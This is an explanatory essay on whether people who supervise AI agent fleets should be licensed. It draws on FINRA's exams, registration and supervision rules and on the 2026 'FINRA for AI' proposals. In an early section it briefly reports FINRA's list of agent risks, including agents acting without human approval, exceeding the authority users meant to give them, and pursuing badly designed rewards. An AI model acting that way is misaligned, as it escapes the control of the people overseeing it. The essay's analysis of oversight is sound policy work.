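# Licensing and Qualification Exams for People Who Supervise AI Agents

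## What supervisors of AI agents do and what a license would add

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools, without a person directing each step. Companies run many agents at once and make a few people responsible for them. In a hypothetical example, one supervisor at a firm that settles travel-insurance claims oversees 80 agents. Some read claims and write to customers for missing receipts, some look for signs of fraud, and some pay out money. When an agent is about to reject a claim or pay a large one, the software holds the action until she decides. She can approve, correct or refuse it, and she can shut an agent down.

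If each agent sends her one such decision every ten minutes, she gets 480 an hour, or one every seven and a half seconds. If a proper review takes a minute, she can review 60 of them. She either leaves the other 420 waiting, along with the customers, or approves them unread. A nominal sign-off is an approval by someone who did not do, or could not have done, the review it implies. Much of the argument about licensing is over whether a license would reduce the number of nominal sign-offs or only mean that licensed people give them.

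Her 80 agents are a fleet, meaning the agents that one organization runs at the same time under common supervision. She is the fleet's supervisor, the person assigned to watch, approve, correct or stop its work. Her span of control is the number of agents, or of agent actions, she is accountable for. One number can change without the other. If the firm switches to a model that works twice as fast, she still has 80 agents but now gets 960 decisions an hour.

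In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) compares a language model that produces text on request to a copilot, and an agent to an autopilot. Monitoring is one of the old remedies in law and economics for problems that arise when one party acts on behalf of another, but Kolt thinks it might fail with AI agents because nobody can interpret their decisions and they work at such speed and scale.

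Financial regulators have started to describe the problem too. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization, a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. It works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive vice president Ruppert sorted the agents that member firms are beginning to explore into six types: those that converse with people, develop software, detect fraud, watch for market abuse and money laundering, automate business processes, and execute trades. He also listed seven risks. Agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, take steps that are hard to trace, mishandle sensitive data, lack knowledge of the field, or pursue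 a badly designed reward, and they also have the usual faults of generative AI, such as bias and made-up facts.

Ruppert writes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A manager with 80 clerks depends on them to notice when something seems wrong and report it, but someone supervising agents can rely on this much less.

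FINRA Rule 3110 requires a brokerage to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, whatever technology it uses. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, lists points that firms "may wish to consider", including where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict them. The list contains no ratio of people to agents and no exam. Ruppert's post has a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements. A brokerage could therefore assign one person to ten agents or to ten thousand, but it would have to defend the choice under the general standard of reasonable design.

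### Why firms are tempted to cut supervision

A supervision minimum is a binding rule on the least supervision a firm must provide, such as one supervisor on duty per 80 agents. Keeping a supervisor on duty is expensive because agents can run all 168 hours of the week and a person works about 40, so each seat takes a little over four people to fill. If the claims firm runs 800 agents around the clock, one supervisor per 80 agents means ten seats, or 42 people, who cost $6.3 million a year at $150,000 each. One supervisor per 400 agents means two seats and about $1.3 million a year. The firm would save about $5 million a year by moving to the lower level of supervision, with no immediate visible effect.

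Firms use agents partly to lower costs, which Ruppert mentions among the attractions of agents. A firm that employs 42 people while its rivals employ eight or nine has to charge more for the same service, and it may lose the contract even if its managers want the larger staff. The basic economic case for a minimum staff size is that it removes this disadvantage by binding every competitor.

This argument is based on incentives, not on evidence of how firms have behaved. Firms also have incentives in the other direction, because they lose money on claims paid by mistake and customers can sue over claims wrongly rejected. They would probably cut most where the harm from a mistake falls on someone else or appears years later.

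### Exams, registers, licenses and certificates

"Qualified", "certified" and "licensed" mean different things, though people use them interchangeably. The differences show up when something goes wrong, such as when the night supervisor carelessly approves four hundred bad rejections, her employer fires her, and she applies for the same job at another company the next week.

If the law requires only a qualification exam, a test that a person must pass before doing a regulated job, nothing stops a supervisor who has passed from moving to a new employer and supervising AI agents there. Registration is the entry of a named person in a regulator's register, without which that person may not do the job. The new employer has to register her, so the regulator at least learns where she has gone and may have grounds to refuse. A license is a legally required permission to do certain work, granted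 by a public or delegated body that can withdraw it. If that body withdraws her license, no firm may let her supervise a fleet of agents.

Firm certification is an employer's own finding that a member of staff is fit for a role, as in the UK regime for financial firms. When a supervisor changes jobs, her old employer's finding ends and her new employer makes its own. A private certificate is a credential that a training or professional body sells or awards and that no law requires. A firm may hire her whether she holds several of these certificates or none.

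A regulator can combine exams, a register and the power to withdraw permission to do the job. FINRA, for instance, uses both exams and a register. An exam tests knowledge on one day, a register shows the regulator who is doing the job, and the power to withdraw permission lets the regulator respond to the person's conduct afterwards.

The drawback is that license holders can keep their exclusive rights after their duties have weakened. *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), an article about AI developers by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, describes a license as excluding everyone who lacks one and imposing duties on those who have one. The commission, which licenses radio frequencies in the US, oversees more than three million licenses. In the former chairman's experience, broadcasters got their duties weakened over the years but kept their exclusive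 rights. The same could happen with supervisors of AI agents. A license would limit how many people can do the job and probably raise their pay, and if their duties wore away, the public would be paying for checks that supervisors no longer performed.

### Supervisor, firm, agent or model

A legislature that wants licensing in AI also has to decide what to license. It could license the supervisor, whose license would follow her from job to job. It could require firms to hold a license before they run a fleet of agents. It could license the agent, meaning one particular program with its instructions and tools. Or it could license the underlying model, which one developer trains and thousands of firms then build agents on.

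Most public talk of "licensing AI" has been about models and the companies that train them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. The former chairman objected in the Brookings essay that free, downloadable models leave a large hole in such a scheme, much as anyone with a laptop and a cheap transmitter can run a pirate radio station. Licensing agents is also difficult because they can change within days of being licensed. The claims firm can rewrite an agent's instructions or replace its model, and somebody has to decide whether the license still covers it.

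Licensing supervisors partly answers the pirate-radio objection, because a regulator can find a business with employees and customers more easily than it can find a copy of a file. Licensing does nothing about a person running a fleet of agents from home.

On the night with 420 unread decisions an hour, the model may have been working exactly as its developer promised, and each agent may have been within its expected error rate. A regulator that licenses firms can act against the company for its staffing, while one that licenses supervisors can act against the supervisor, who approved the claims unread but probably did not choose to oversee 80 agents.

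### When a supervision minimum is enforceable

A supervision minimum is enforceable if an inspector can count it, tie it to a named person or firm, check it against records, and punish a breach. A rule that firms must ensure "adequate human oversight" fails because an inspector cannot count it. A rule requiring one supervisor on duty per 80 agents meets these conditions much better, though it is less simple than it looks.

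Agents are hard to count. An agent can start others to handle parts of its task, so 80 agents may become 800 within five minutes. A firm could also combine ten agents into one that does all ten jobs, and meet the staffing minimum without hiring anyone. A rule based on the number of actions that need approval might be harder to game, but it would have to define an action.

An inspector needs a roster of who was logged in and a log of what the agents did. FINRA's 2026 chapter mentions storing prompts and outputs and tracking agents' actions, but only as things for firms to consider. If firms can choose whether to keep logs, an inspector may find none.

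A license helps meet the remaining conditions, a name and a penalty. It establishes who was responsible for the fleet at a given time, such as 3 a.m., and the regulator can take it away from that person. It does not help anyone count agents, and it does not create logs. Without a license, a firm could also supply the name by designating in writing who supervises a given activity, and the regulator could then fine the firm.

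A rule can be enforceable without being effective. An inspector may be able to confirm that a licensed supervisor sat at her screen for all eight hours, but not whether she read anything. Logs of how long each approval took would help a good deal, because four hundred approvals at two seconds each are hard to explain if she was reading what she approved.

### The 2026 proposals for a "FINRA for AI"

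Policymakers in Washington spent the summer of 2026 discussing a "FINRA for AI." None of the main proposals would have applied to the night shift at the claims firm, although the phrase suggests they would settle the question of supervisors.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces how the idea spread. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who researches AI governance, had proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organization in April. He says the key features of such bodies are that membership is mandatory, the industry pays, and a government agency can direct or veto their actions. In June, Google proposed its own version, a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Companies would join if they had developed a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. The threshold would initially be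 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, until a capability test replaced it. For AI below that level, Google saw no need for new regulatory regimes and preferred existing law, amended in places.

In July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis followed with a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calling for a standards body much like FINRA, funded mostly by industry. Developers would at first show it their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US, which amounts to a license for models. Developers of lesser models would be exempt. The essay's only mention of individual staff is that the leading labs should be encouraged to vet key personnel. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's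 Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC, according to people familiar with the plan. The sources said the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it.

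The idea of a FINRA for AI had unusually broad support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists the chief executives of Microsoft, Block and Box as backers and reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who generally opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government control of frontier AI. Kahn also reports complaints about FINRA, chiefly that it is too lenient with the brokerages that fund it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role.

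The June executive order on advanced AI gave the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models, but it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported that Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, repeated in July that there would be no formal licensing.

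Officials drafted a second executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for the companies that make state-of-the-art models. They circulated it internally, but it then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In early September the administration was still "reportedly considering" the plan, according to Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). It is now December, and Hassabis's deadline is less than four weeks away.

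Hoefer said explicitly that ordinary companies using someone else's model should stay outside such a body. The other proposals draw the line in about the same place. They borrow FINRA's structure of industry funding and federal oversight but mostly leave out its regulation of individuals. Google cites state bar associations, which exist to admit and discipline individual lawyers, as a precedent, but only companies could join its FARO. Thomas comes closest by suggesting licensed safety officers, but they would work for the developers and sign off on tests of models.

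Size is another difference. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, as Hoefer notes, while a body for frontier developers might begin with a handful. A regulator for people who supervise agents would have to deal with insurers, hospitals, retailers and any other organization that runs a fleet of agents, so it would be much closer to FINRA in size than the bodies people have called a "FINRA for AI" would be.

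### Where the three views part

Some people would license the night supervisor because they think someone who could lose a license would read more carefully and have a reason to refuse an impossible workload. Others expect her to sign without reviewing, licensed or not, because 480 decisions an hour are too many to review, and they suspect the license would mainly give the firm someone to blame. Still others would hold the managers who set the workload or the firm as a whole responsible, or would build limits into the agents' software. These groups disagree on four questions, and there is evidence on each: whether passing an exam changes what people do on the job, how many agents one person can supervise, whether requiring a set number of licensed staff works, and whether the threat of a personal penalty makes supervisors more careful or only more defensive and harder to recruit.

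## How FINRA examines, registers and disciplines individuals

FINRA's regulation of individuals, which the "FINRA for AI" proposals mostly leave out, starts with its registration rule. *1210. Registration Requirements* says that anyone engaged in the investment banking or securities business of a FINRA member brokerage must be registered in every category that fits their work, unless an exemption applies. They may not do work in categories where they aren't registered.

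The categories fall into two levels. Representatives sell, trade, work on deals or write research, and principals manage the business. FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* defines principals by what they do, and includes the chief executive and anyone who carries out a task that FINRA's rules reserve for a principal. If a firm gives a clerk such a task, it must register the clerk as a principal or give the task to someone else.

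### From the first exam to the register

Joan, a hypothetical graduate, wants to sell securities and later run a sales office. She first takes the Securities Industry Essentials exam (SIE), a test of general knowledge that FINRA created when it restructured its exams, under a proposal that the SEC (2017) published for comment. The SIE has 75 multiple-choice questions, a time limit of an hour and 45 minutes, a pass mark of 70 and a fee of $100 (Almazora, 2026). Anyone aged 18 or over can take it without an employer. A pass is valid for four years, but it does not allow Joan to do any securities business.

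For the next step, Joan needs a member firm to sponsor her. Before the firm applies to register her, FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires it to investigate her character, business reputation, qualifications and experience. The application is Form U4, which covers her past jobs and any criminal charges, regulatory actions, customer complaints and unpaid court judgments. The firm needs written procedures for checking the form within 30 days of filing it, including a search of public records. Because applicants need a sponsoring firm, a freelancer who supervises AI agents for several companies would not fit this model unless a regulator changed it.

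Joan then takes the Series 7, the exam for general securities representatives. It has 125 questions, lasts three hours and 45 minutes, costs $395 and requires a score of 72, according to Almazora. After passing both exams, she can sell a broad range of products, including corporate securities, options and mutual funds.

Over 70 percent of people who first sat the SIE, the Series 7 or the supervisors' exam in 2024 passed on the first attempt, according to the SEC's *Proposed Rule Change To Amend FINRA Rule 1210 (Registration Requirements)* (2026). Those who fail can try again after a wait, which FINRA will shorten in January 2027. FINRA keeps the questions confidential and treats cheating as misconduct. A firm's employee who cheats can lose the result and face disciplinary action, and someone who cheats on the SIE before finding an employer can lose the right to retake it.

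Once Joan's registration takes effect, she has an entry in the Central Registration Depository, the industry's register, that lists her employer, registration categories and exams.

A few years later the firm wants her to run an office, so she takes the Series 24, the exam for general securities principals. *Series 24 Exam Details*, from the exam-course company Kaplan Financial, lists 150 questions, a time limit of three hours and 45 minutes, and a pass mark of 70 percent. FINRA's *Series 24* divides the questions among the five main job functions of a principal.

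Supervisors who take the Series 24 usually also have to pass the exam for the work they supervise. To supervise stock traders, a person must first register as a trader, and to supervise investment bankers, as an investment banking representative. One exception is the principal in charge of a firm's financial reports, who takes only the exam for that role. If a regulator licensed agent supervisors the same way, a person supervising agents that process insurance claims would have to qualify in insurance claims as well as in supervision.

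FINRA requires no minimum time as a representative before someone registers as a general securities principal, so Joan could in theory pass the Series 7 and the Series 24 in the same month. But if the firm wants her to act as a principal before she passes, FINRA allows it for only 120 days and requires 18 months' experience as a representative within the previous five years. In exceptional cases FINRA can also waive an exam at the firm's request, and experience in a related field may be reason enough.

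### Designation under Rule 3110

A firm puts a principal in charge of people by designating her in writing; registration alone does not do this. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires the firm to designate a principal for each type of business it conducts and for each office of supervisory jurisdiction, which is an office that does sensitive work such as approving new accounts or holding customers' money. The firm must also assign every registered person to a registered supervisor, who in some cases can be a representative. Finally, it must make reasonable efforts to determine that its supervisors have the experience or training for the job, a judgment the exam rules leave out.

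A firm's written procedures must list its supervisors' titles, registration status, locations and responsibilities. The firm must also keep, for at least three years, a record of their names and the dates when each was a designated supervisor. An inspector who finds a bad trade from last March can then look up who was supposed to be supervising the desk that made it.

Joan may not supervise her own activities, and the people she supervises may not decide her pay or whether she keeps her job. A firm too small to meet these requirements has to document why. The firm keeps final responsibility for supervision no matter how many supervisors it designates.

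The firm's procedures must provide for a registered principal, such as Joan, to review all transactions and record the review in writing. But a supplement to the rule lets the firm use a risk-based system that directs the principal's attention to the trades most likely to break the rules, so that nobody has to review every trade in detail. For correspondence, the record must identify the reviewer, the item, the date and any action taken on a significant regulatory issue. FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review."

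If those two provisions applied to AI agents, one would let the claims supervisor leave most of her 480 decisions an hour to a software filter, provided the firm could show that the filter was reasonably designed. But under the other, any decisions she had to review and approved without reading would count as unreviewed, and the firm would be in breach even though every approval carried a registered person's name.

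Rule 3110 sets no maximum number of people or trades per supervisor, but it does presume that one principal will not run two offices of supervisory jurisdiction, because the principal in charge of such an office must be there in person on a regular basis. A firm that assigns one principal two offices must consider whether the principal has "the capacity and time" to supervise both, among other factors, and write down why the arrangement is reasonable. FINRA can then challenge that reasoning. A similar presumption could work for AI agents, with firms having to justify in writing any decision to assign one supervisor more than a set number.

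### Continuing education and lapse

Joan has to keep learning after she passes. FINRA runs a yearly course, the Regulatory Element, and her firm has to provide training of its own. If she falls behind on the Regulatory Element, FINRA will not let her add a new registration category or register with another firm until she catches up. She also has to attend a compliance meeting or interview at least once a year.

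Once Joan has been out of the industry for two years, she has to retake her representative and principal exams, the Series 7 and Series 24, to return. After four years, she has to retake the SIE too. She can avoid this by keeping up approved continuing education while she is away. FINRA pauses these time limits for people on active military service.

Two years may be about right for securities law, which changes slowly, but it would be too long for AI. Someone who last supervised agents in December 2024 would know little about the ones firms run now. A regulator would probably want a shorter period or a refresher course on particular systems.

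### A minimum counted in registered people

FINRA Rule 1210 requires every member firm with more than one person to have at least two officers or partners registered as general securities principals. A firm with a narrow business can instead have two principals in the category that matches that business, and FINRA can waive the requirement if circumstances "indicate conclusively" that the firm needs only one. FINRA's *Standards for Admission* applies the same minimum to new applicants, so a firm without two principals usually cannot open.

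Every firm also needs a principal who answers for its financial reports, a principal financial officer and a principal operations officer. One person can fill all three roles at an introducing firm, which passes its customers' trades to another firm for settlement. A firm that settles its own trades must appoint different people as financial officer and operations officer, unless it is small enough to get a waiver. A firm that does investment banking, research, securities trading or options business needs a principal for each of those activities.

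An inspector can check all this against the register in minutes. The likely purpose of requiring a second principal is to keep a firm from depending on one unchecked person, since principals may not supervise themselves.

A brokerage needs at least two general securities principals whether it has five employees or 10,000. Under Rule 3110, the number of designated supervisors grows with offices and lines of business, but the volume of work affects it only through the general requirement that supervision be reasonably designed. Applied unchanged to AI, the two-principal minimum would require the claims firm to employ two licensed people whether it ran 80 agents or 80,000. FINRA's example shows that a regulator can enforce a minimum number of registered people, but it is weak support for a ratio such as one supervisor per 80 agents.

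### Registering people who do not do the job

A firm might want to register people who don't need the registration yet, so that they could fill a vacancy at short notice and would not have to retake exams after two years in another department. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), restricted this. NASD's rule *1021. Registration Requirements* limited when a firm could maintain a principal registration. People in the industry called it "parking" when a firm registered somebody only to keep a qualification from lapsing.

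The current rule, in force since October 2018, is much looser. It lets a firm register any of its associated persons (roughly, its staff and owners) as a representative or principal, as well as people who do securities work at a foreign affiliate. FINRA calls these permissive registrations. It still forbids registrations that fall outside Rule 1210, so a firm cannot register someone who has no connection with it.

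People with permissive registrations must follow all FINRA rules relevant to their work and complete the Regulatory Element. Their day-to-day manager does not need to be registered, but the firm must assign them a registered supervisor, who periodically checks with that manager that they are not working outside their assigned functions. If the person is registered as a principal, the registered supervisor must also be a principal.

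If a regulator required one licensed supervisor per 80 AI agents and counted licenses, a firm could comply by licensing its accountants and receptionists while leaving one person to watch the agents. The regulator would have to count only the designated supervisors who are on shift. Letting firms license spare people is still useful, because a firm that must have ten supervisors on duty at all hours needs someone to call when one of them is ill.

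### What gives the register force

FINRA is a private body that has power over Joan because she works for a member firm, and she accepts that power in writing when she signs Form U4. It cannot subpoena ordinary members of the public, but under its Rule 8210, its staff can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from her. If she ignores a demand completely, the standard penalty is a bar from the industry. FINRA keeps its jurisdiction over her for at least two years after her registration ends, so she cannot avoid these demands by resigning.

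FINRA registration works as a license. If Joan breaks the rules, FINRA can censure her, fine her, suspend her, revoke her registration or bar her. If it revokes her registration, she has to pass the exam again before she can return. If it imposes a full bar, no member firm may employ her in any capacity, including clerical work. She can contest the case before a hearing panel, appeal within FINRA, and then go to the SEC and the federal courts.

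When she leaves a firm, it has 30 days to file Form U5, which gives the reason for her departure. Under FINRA Rule 3110, her next firm must review her most recent Form U5 within 60 days of applying to register her, or show that it made reasonable efforts to get it. Customers can look her up on BrokerCheck, a free public website that shows her employers, exams, disciplinary history and certain customer complaints.

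Under such a system, the night supervisor who lost her job for approving four hundred bad rejections would find it harder to start again at another company. But the new employer could have her working for weeks before it read her old employer's form. The old employer would also choose the wording, and if it wrote only that she had left by mutual agreement, the new employer would learn very little.

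### The 2016 rule for people who build trading algorithms

The closest precedent for licensing people who answer for autonomous software is a FINRA rule about trading algorithms. By the mid-2010s brokerages were trading through software on a large scale, but FINRA registered the traders and not developers who only wrote the software. FINRA asked for comments on extending registration to these developers in March 2015 and filed a proposal in February 2016, which appeared in the Federal Register (2016). The SEC (2016) approved it that April, and it took effect on January 30, 2017, according to The National Law Review. The requirement is now part of Rule 1220.

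FINRA was worried about algorithms that broke market rules. It had seen software that did not check orders for accuracy, flooded markets with messages, traded with itself, or sold shares short without marking the orders as short sales or confirming that the shares could be borrowed. Some firms also had poor risk controls.

#### Which software counts

Under the rule, software counts as an algorithmic trading strategy if it creates or sends orders automatically, or does the same with messages about orders, for example to cancel one. The definition excludes systems that only pass on whole orders to a market. FINRA's examples include programs that exploit price gaps between an index and its components, hedge automatically, or split a large order into small pieces so that it moves the price less. A program that recommends a portfolio but cannot send the orders does not count.

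FINRA meant its rule to cover systems that trade "without material intervention by any person." The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents trading firms, wanted the rule to also cover partly automated tools because they can cause the same problems. FINRA declined, but said it would consider a broader rule once it had some experience with the narrow one.

The definition does not depend on how the software reaches its decisions. If a brokerage lets an AI agent send stock orders by itself, the agent seems to fit the definition, and the person primarily responsible for designing it would have to register. An agent that drafts trades for a human to enter probably would not fit. The rule covers only trading in stocks and some related securities, so it would not apply to any agent at the claims firm.

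#### Who has to register

The duty falls on people who are "primarily responsible" for the design, development or significant modification of such a strategy, and on those who supervise or direct that work from day to day. FINRA did not want to register everyone who touches the code. It asked each firm to work out who was responsible and explained the idea with examples:

- One person designs the strategy, writes the code and directs later changes. Only that person registers.
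- A head trader explains the desired strategy to a lead developer, who runs a team that builds it. The lead developer registers, and so does the person on the business side who is primarily responsible for the design. A junior developer on the team presumably does not.
- A committee comes up with a strategy and approves it, and some of its members work in sales or research. The members do not all have to register, as long as the firm designates a registered person as primarily responsible for defining what the strategy must do.

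The committee example covers a problem that would come up often with AI agents. A product manager, an engineer, a lawyer and a vendor may all have shaped what an agent does, but the firm has to pick someone.

FINRA does not require a lead developer's boss in the technology department to register if that boss does not direct the work day to day. The firm can instead assign the developer to a registered supervisor on the trading side, outside the normal reporting line.

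A significant modification is generally any change to the code that affects the strategy's logic and functioning. Replacing a strategy's benchmark counts, but changing market data vendors generally does not. This test would be harder to apply to an AI agent, because new instructions or a new model can change its behavior a lot without the firm editing its own code. If such changes counted, a registered person might have to take responsibility for several a week.

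The provisions on bought software are probably the most relevant to firms that use agents, because most of these firms build on somebody else's model. If an outside company builds an algorithm entirely on its own, its developers do not have to register. But if a brokerage orders a custom algorithm, the brokerage employee who directs the outside company must register. Even when a firm uses an off-the-shelf algorithm unchanged, the Federal Register notice requires the person who monitors or reviews its performance to hold a trader's registration. The older rule for traders already included that requirement, so brokerages have had a version of the supervisor's license for years, at least for software that trades stocks.

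The rule does not limit how many algorithms one registered person may answer for.

#### The exam and FINRA's reasons for it

Developers covered by the rule must register as Securities Traders, so they take the same exam as human traders, the Series 57, and have the same continuing education requirements. New registrants now also need to pass the SIE. The Series 57 is fairly short, with 50 questions compared to 75 on the investment banking exam, according to FINRA's *Qualification Exams*.

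FINRA's main argument was that developers might not know the securities rules, and that better knowledge could prevent some of the bad conduct. It wanted at least one person who understood both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the result would comply, and it expected that person's knowledge to influence the rest of the team. The SEC accepted this reasoning. The exam covers trading rules and does not test whether someone can write safe software.

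Others saw the rule as a way to assign blame. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA peeks behind the trading algorithms curtain* (2016) summarized the rule's premise: humans build all algorithms, and those humans should be qualified and easy to identify so that they can be held accountable. The National Law Review pointed out that registration would let FINRA discipline people involved in creating algorithms that break the rules. In its filing, FINRA also complained that developers might claim they did not have to know their firm's obligations, and it wanted firms to have identified who was responsible.

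Susquehanna International Group, a trading firm, made the strongest objections. It argued that robust controls in the systems were the best way to prevent improper trading, and that requiring registration would drive good developers away from FINRA's members, leaving worse ones to write the algorithms. It preferred training technology staff without registering them, and chaperones for unregistered developers. FINRA agreed that controls were critical, but replied that an algorithm can run exactly as its developers intended and still break the law if nobody built the legal limits into it. It also did not think in-house training could replace an exam.

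Both arguments apply to supervisors of AI agents, though FINRA's is weaker there. A developer who learns a rule can write it into the software once and have it apply to every order, while a supervisor has to remember it for each approval, several hundred times an hour.

#### Whether the rule worked

FINRA's filing contains very little baseline data for evaluating the rule. FINRA asked firms how many people the rule would cover and what compliance would cost, but nobody sent an estimate. It concluded that it could not accurately estimate the number of people either, and had only anecdotal information that the number was significant at some firms. The filing describes kinds of misconduct but does not count cases or separate those caused by ignorance of the rules from those caused by bugs or intent. Without these figures, it would be hard to show that any drop in violations after January 2017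 happened because developers had passed the Series 57.

The SEC received one comment letter, which supported the rule. It did not ask for more, and approved the rule because it believed that better education "may reduce" the misconduct FINRA had identified.

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, suggested focusing the rule on the firms with the most influence on the market, and running new rules of this kind as pilots or giving them an expiry date. FINRA rejected both ideas, arguing that everyone in a registration category should have the right qualifications and that regular reviews of the exam's content would keep the requirement up to date. Those reviews can change the exam questions, but they do not measure whether developers' algorithms break fewer rules.

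## The case for licensing supervisors

FINRA defended its 2016 rule for algorithm developers mostly by what they would learn from the exam. The argument for licensing people who supervise AI agents relies on more than that. It has four premises:

1. A register lets an inspector find the person who was responsible for a fleet at a given time, even after she has changed jobs.
2. An exam sets a floor of knowledge, so nobody supervises agents without knowing how they go wrong.
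3. The threat of losing a license reaches the supervisor herself, while a fine on the firm may cost her nothing.
4. A credential that comes from outside the firm lets her refuse an employer's demand.

Someone who thinks exams teach very little could accept the other three premises, and a legislature could create a register without an exam. But a full license is worth the extra trouble only if the threat of losing it changes what supervisors do, or if holding one helps them say no.

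### Whom the existing proposals would license

Several people have proposed licensing individuals who work with AI, but most of the proposals would leave out the night supervisor at the claims firm.

Thomas's safety officers could need a license from the self-regulatory organization. The license would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another employer. They would also sit on a cross-firm committee with a direct line to the organization's board. He wants them to have the kind of professional home that actuaries and lawyers have. The organization would have only a handful of developers as members, so this would probably cover a few dozen people, and none of them would be watching agents at work.

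In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the Fordham law professor Sharma (2025) proposes licensing far more people: the engineers who build commercial AI products, except academic researchers and open-source contributors. A federal licensing board would decide what counts as engineering, such as whether testing a model does. Engineers would have to show competence, follow binding technical and ethical standards, and answer to a disciplinary tribunal. The people who built the claims firm's agents might need this license, but the person who watches the agents overnight would not.

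*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, would require a license for anyone who uses a system in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. Getting one would take five to 12 hours of online study and a test. People who supervise agents in that category would need the license, but so would everyone else who uses those systems. An essay in TIME argues for something similar based on the US military, where service members have to complete courses and oral exams before they may drive a ship. The essay also proposes qualifying organizations, much as an aircraft carrier and its pilots have to qualify together.

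The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, came closer to the supervisor's job in *AI Agents* (2025). It asked Congress to require that a professional review and approve any agent action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure. Its examples are a physician, a compliance officer, a grid engineer and an authorized official. It did not recommend a new license or exam. Physicians already have licenses, but many compliance officers don't, and the term "authorized official" doesn't imply any particular qualification. At the claims firm, such a rule might cover a large payment but not a wrongful rejection, which moves no money.

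*Control 2.12*, an unofficial guide to applying FINRA's supervision rule to AI agents, assigns registered principals to supervise customer-facing agents. They would use statistical sampling, and a person would approve high-risk actions. The guide applies an ordinary FINRA registration to new work, and the principal's exam is about running a brokerage.

The case for licensing supervisors of agents therefore has to rely on arguments about engineers, safety officers and users, and some of those arguments are weaker for supervisors.

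### An inspection at the insurer

Suppose a law requires one licensed supervisor on duty per 80 agents, and an insurer runs 400 AI claims agents. It needs five supervisors on duty at all times, which takes a staff of 21. In December, an inspector asks who was on duty at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday in September.

Without a register, the inspector has to rely on the firm's roster and logs. The roster lists five names and the logs show five logins. The logs also show that a storm had grounded flights that night and the firm had started 30 more agents to handle the claims. That brought the total to 430 agents, which required six supervisors. She can fine the firm for being one short without knowing anything about the five people, but she can't find out much more. The only evidence that they were trained is in the firm's own files. One of them has since left, and the firm has an old phone number for him.

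If there is a register, she looks up the five names and finds that one has never held a license. Another has two employers listed, so she asks the second company for its roster and finds that he was on duty there at 3 a.m. the same night. The man who left is now working for a third company. If the regulator has powers like FINRA's, she can make him testify, and he tells her that he wasn't working that night and a colleague used his login.

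The inspector could do most of the counting without a register. The register helped her with supervisors who moved between firms, worked for two at once, or had information the insurer didn't want her to hear. If all 21 of an insurer's supervisors stayed for ten years, the register would add much less.

### What an exam could guarantee

Sharma's main example of bad AI engineering is from the Covid pandemic, when developers quickly produced hundreds of tools for diagnosing patients or predicting how they would fare. One review she cites covered 731 systems and found five that predicted adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Another examined 62 and found none fit for clinical use. The reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools.

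An exam could test for errors of that kind, but many of the people who made them were researchers who might well have passed. One team built, tested and deployed its system within four weeks, so haste explains these failures about as well as lack of knowledge does.

An exam for supervisors at the insurer could cover how agents fail, what the policies promise, what the law requires when an insurer rejects a claim, and how to shut an agent down, which anyone on duty at 3 a.m. should know. Deciding what the exam should test about good supervision is harder, because there are few agreed standards.

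The law professor Bryan Choi has a similar worry about AI engineers, and doubts that courts should hold them to a professional standard of care when the field is so young. Sharma replies that the field's youth is the reason to create a profession, which would then write the standards. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) argued that professions start with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. She admires the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, one revision of which took six years and thousands of experts. Almost no company ran AI agents six years ago, so a manual for supervising them would have to be written much faster.

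### A penalty the employer does not control

The insurer's shareholders bear the cost of a fine. The supervisor who approved four hundred bad rejections faces consequences only if her managers decide to punish her, and they may not want to, since fast approvals keep costs down. They might be more likely to fire a slow supervisor. A regulator that can revoke her license has a reason to punish her for approving too fast, and her employer can't overrule it.

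Sharma expects the risk of losing a license to make professionals careful: "when your license is on the line, you don't cut it close". Her examples are physicians who lost their licenses for spreading misinformation about Covid vaccines, and an ethics board in Washington that recommended disbarring Rudy Giuliani. That misconduct was very public, but nobody outside the insurer sees a supervisor approve a claim in two seconds, so the threat works only if someone checks the logs.

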